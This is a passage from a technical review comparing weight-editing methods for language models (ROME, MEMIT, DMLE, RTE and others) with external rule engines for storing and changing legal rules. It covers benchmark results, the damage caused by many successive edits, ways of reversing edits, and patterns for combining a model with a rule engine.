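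Wang and colleagues found that, in GPT-J, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, and numerical cases on layers 13 to 15. Their method, DMLE, therefore makes one MEMIT-style update to early layers for formulas and descriptions, and another to middle layers for numerical cases. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in per cent, as judged by another language model.

| Method | Stated rule | Rephrased rule | Unrelated answers preserved | Numerical cases | Consistent across all three forms |
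|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.2 | 39.8 | 48.1 | 33.9 | 15.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| GRACE | 92.3 | 1.3 | – | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Rule in the prompt | 92.6 | 66.7 | – | 52.8 | 27.2 |
| DMLE | 96.5 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 63.5 | 85.5 |

GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores replacement values for the model's internal states and uses them when a new input closely matches a stored one. It repeats a stated rule well and almost never applies it to anything else.

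DMLE's large lead in consistency comes mostly from editing all three forms and partly from the choice of layers. On the related model Qwen2-7B, MEMIT scored 19.6% for consistency when it edited one form at a time. A version that edited all three forms in the same fixed layers scored 82.5%, and DMLE scored 87.6%. The choice of layers mattered more for numerical cases, where that version scored 50.6% and DMLE scored 64.6%. Because DMLE edits a worked numerical case along with the formula, these scores don't show how often a model can derive cases from the formula alone. On LLaMA-3-8B, DMLE got even the stated rule right only 54% of the time.

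Zhou and colleagues tested what happens as rules accumulate. They used a language model to help write legal rules and medical classifications with matching cases, and added historical events. The mixed set has 9,450 rules and about ten cases per rule. The next table gives F1 scores for Llama 2 7B. RTE is Zhou and colleagues' own method, and "all" means every rule in the test portion.

| Rules edited | ROME: stated rule | ROME: new cases | GRACE: stated rule | GRACE: new cases | RTE: stated rule | RTE: new cases |
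|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.9 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 3.9 | 83.0 | 68.7 |
| 10 | 37.7 | 45.4 | 88.2 | 0.6 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 94.0 | 2.2 | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.8 | 1.9 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

ROME handled new cases well after three edits but had lost nearly all of that ability after a hundred. RTE held up best, though its score on new cases still ended below 40. It keeps the model frozen and uses a second network to compress each rule into a block of numbers, stored in a "RuleBank". The system then feeds the relevant blocks to the model with each question.

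F1 is also a lenient measure for a law. An answer of "12-month license suspension and a $1000 fine" shares six of its seven words with the correct "6-month license suspension and a $1000 fine" and scores 86, although the suspension is twice as long.

Neither benchmark tests exceptions to a rule, so there is no measurement of how an edited model would answer the question about the bus driver. Zhou and colleagues test models on the stated rule, its paraphrases and the cases that follow from it. Wang and colleagues left out rules with many conditions because such rules are hard to express consistently in three forms.

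### Damage after many edits

Repeated edits can also harm abilities unrelated to the edited rule. When Zhou and colleagues used ROME to enter cases one by one, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 97.65% to zero. The drop is clear, although the starting figure is implausibly high for Llama 2 7B and may be relative to the unedited model's score.

Most other tests of long editing sequences use facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that both ROME and MEMIT increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts as edits accumulated, although MEMIT forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that models lose general ability because repeated edits gradually disrupt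 a few dominant directions in each weight matrix. Their remedy, REVIVE, protects those directions, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits.

Another method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes for which Δ*k* = 0 at the keys whose values should be preserved. Those values could not change if all the keys were known, but AlphaEdit estimates the keys from a sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the protection is therefore approximate and that unintended changes grow with successive edits. In the medical tests of *Beyond Memorization* (2025), AlphaEdit still preserved other subjects much better than ROME did.

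Newer designs do better. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a table of entries that the model looks up by short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model keeps over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains a model on stories and multi-step questions about the new knowledge. After five batches in a row, the model had lost little of what it learned earlier, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had not fallen.

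The usual checks can miss the damage that editing does to a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method, with 1,000 successive edits each. Three fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, even though the edits succeeded every time and unrelated answers looked intact. Anand also measured how strongly each model favored its remembered answer over one in a supplied passage. In a cautiously edited model with an unchanged MMLU score, these preferences varied 36% less from fact to fact than before, so the model had become worse at telling reliable passages from unreliable ones. This matters if the same model must also read rules from an outside store.

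### Keeping rules outside the weights

The simplest outside store is a document that a search program adds to the prompt. The model still has to apply the rule itself, as in the "rule in the prompt" row above. A rule engine is a program that applies written rules to recorded facts for the model, and it can list the steps behind each conclusion.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to couple a language model with a rule engine. In all of them, the model's output is only data, and the rules determine what follows from it.

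In the drink-driving example, the model would read a police report and return the concentration, 0.56%, with the sentence that states it. A program would check that the sentence occurs in the report. The engine would then compare 0.56 with 0.20 and 0.80, check whether the driver was on duty in a bus, and derive the penalty. If the report doesn't mention the driver's job, Handschuh and colleagues' engine treats the job as unknown unless the designer has declared that a missing entry means "no". The designer has to decide in advance whether a report that omits the job should lead to the ordinary penalty or to a question for the police.

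| Pattern | How it divides the work | Evidence from Handschuh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model as Sensor | Model reads text, rules accept or reject each reading | Measured |
| 2. Model as Author | Model drafts rules, a checker tests them, a person adopts them | Measured |
| 3. Model as Translator | Model turns questions into requests and decisions into sentences | Measured |
| 4. Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | Model proposes an action, rules admit or refuse it | Demonstration run |
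| 5. Rules Steer the Model | Rules select each question and its context | Measured |
| 6. Critique and Repair | Model retries after receiving a description of its error | Measured |
| 7. Division by Competence | Model or person handles what the rules leave open | Demonstration run |
| 8. Model as Hypothesis Generator | Model suggests causes, rules test them | Demonstration run |
| 9. Model as Critic of the Rules | Model reviews the rules, a person decides | Pilot on easy cases |
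| 10. Rules Teach the Model | Rules label examples and grade answers | Demonstration run |
| 11. Rule-Governed Memory | Rules admit, replace and withdraw remembered statements | Demonstration run |
| 12. Model Selects, Rules Write | Model picks a passage, rules insert the exact text | Recorded answers only |
| 13. Fail-Safe Union | Rules adopt the strictest of several verdicts | Recorded answers only |

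The strongest measurements concern long lists of rules. In simulated interviews of 4 to 96 questions, the combined system decided all 770 runs correctly. A model that applied the rules from its prompt was right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length up to 48 questions, but in only 39 of 60 with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe. On a collection of 100 agreements, a model alone failed in all six attempts to produce a complete and exact list, while the combined system answered all ten questions correctly.

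On an easy review of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents with the engine. A small model scored 45% with the engine and 60% without it, because it often failed to copy its quotations exactly and the engine rejected correct readings. Handschuh and colleagues tested their own engine, mostly on artificial cases and with one family of models, so the break-even point of about 64 questions may not apply to other systems.

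### Changing a rule and then withdrawing it

Suppose the legislature raises the suspension from six months to nine, and a year later withdraws the change.

To change the weights, the engineer makes a second edit and tests it on paraphrases, new cases and unrelated questions. To withdraw an edit, the engineer could subtract its saved matrix Δ₁, which restores the original weights exactly if nobody has edited the model since. If a later edit Δ₂ set the value at another key *k*₂ to *v*₂, subtracting Δ₁ changes that value to *v*₂ − Δ₁*k*₂, so it stays the same only if Δ₁*k*₂ = 0.

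Researchers have also reversed edits without a saved copy, though so far only edits of facts. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) recovers the original model's outputs by removing the strongest components of a matrix that ROME has edited. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to withdraw some edits and keep others. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the resulting model's answers matched the desired ones for 96% of the withdrawn edits, up from 21%, but for only 74% of the edits meant to be kept.

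Edits can be reversed partly because they often leave the old fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) brought back the original answer for about 75% to 90% of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL by switching off the same set of weights each time. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a method with the same purpose that changes no weights and instead learns a reusable addition to the prompt. This helps an engineer who wants the old rule back, but one who needs it gone faces the same problem as in unlearning.

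In a rule engine, an engineer can change a rule by editing a number, such as changing a 6 to a 9. A checker can then run the old and new rules on stored cases and list every decision that changes before a person adopts the new version. A model can also draft the change. In five trials, a model drafted a rule from one sentence of policy, and all five final rules passed six hidden cases, two of them after one correction. The check covers only the cases it contains, so a draft with "below 0.80%" instead of "up to 0.80%" will pass if no case is at exactly 0.80%.

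Rule-governed memory demonstrates withdrawal with a student who first asks for messages in German and later writes that English is fine. The newer statement overrides the older one without deleting it. If the student asks the system to forget the second message, the engine withdraws every statement that came from it, and the preference for German applies again. The system also deletes stored model answers that contain the message. It would apparently keep an answer that contains only the extracted preference, because the deletion searches for the text of the message.

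Restoring the older statement does what the legislature asked, since it returns the suspension to six months. If the legislature had abolished the penalty altogether, the engineer would have to withdraw both versions. Neither withdrawal changes the model's weights, so the model may still describe a penalty it learned in training to someone who asks it directly, without the engine.

### The case for each

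A model can apply a rule stored in its weights without having the rule's text in the prompt, so it can apply a drink-driving rule in the middle of a conversation even if a search program fails to match the question to that topic. Storing rules in the weights also shortens the prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) trains policies into a model so that a short identifier can replace their full text.

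Including a rule in a model's prompt doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained on the policies but had them in its prompt scored 13.15 and 5.65 on two versions of a test with images. Models trained on policies also followed changed policies in the prompt better. An engineer could therefore train the general policy into the weights and put recent amendments in the prompt, but would then have to repeat those amendments in every prompt, which training was meant to avoid.

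A rule in a store outside the model is easier to inspect. Anyone can read it, see which version applied to a decision, and correct or delete it. The rule engine also compares numbers exactly and treats the exception as an ordinary condition. This approach can fail if the model misreads the case or if the system makes the wrong choice about whether to consult the store.

The outside store suits the drink-driving law better than the weights do, because the penalty depends on exact limits, has an exception and may change. Weights suit knowledge that rarely changes and that the model needs in unpredictable conversations, provided that an occasional wrong answer is acceptable. Provable repair could in principle rule out wrong answers for a region of numerical inputs, but it requires listing the region's corners, and nobody can do that for all the ways to ask about a drunk driver.
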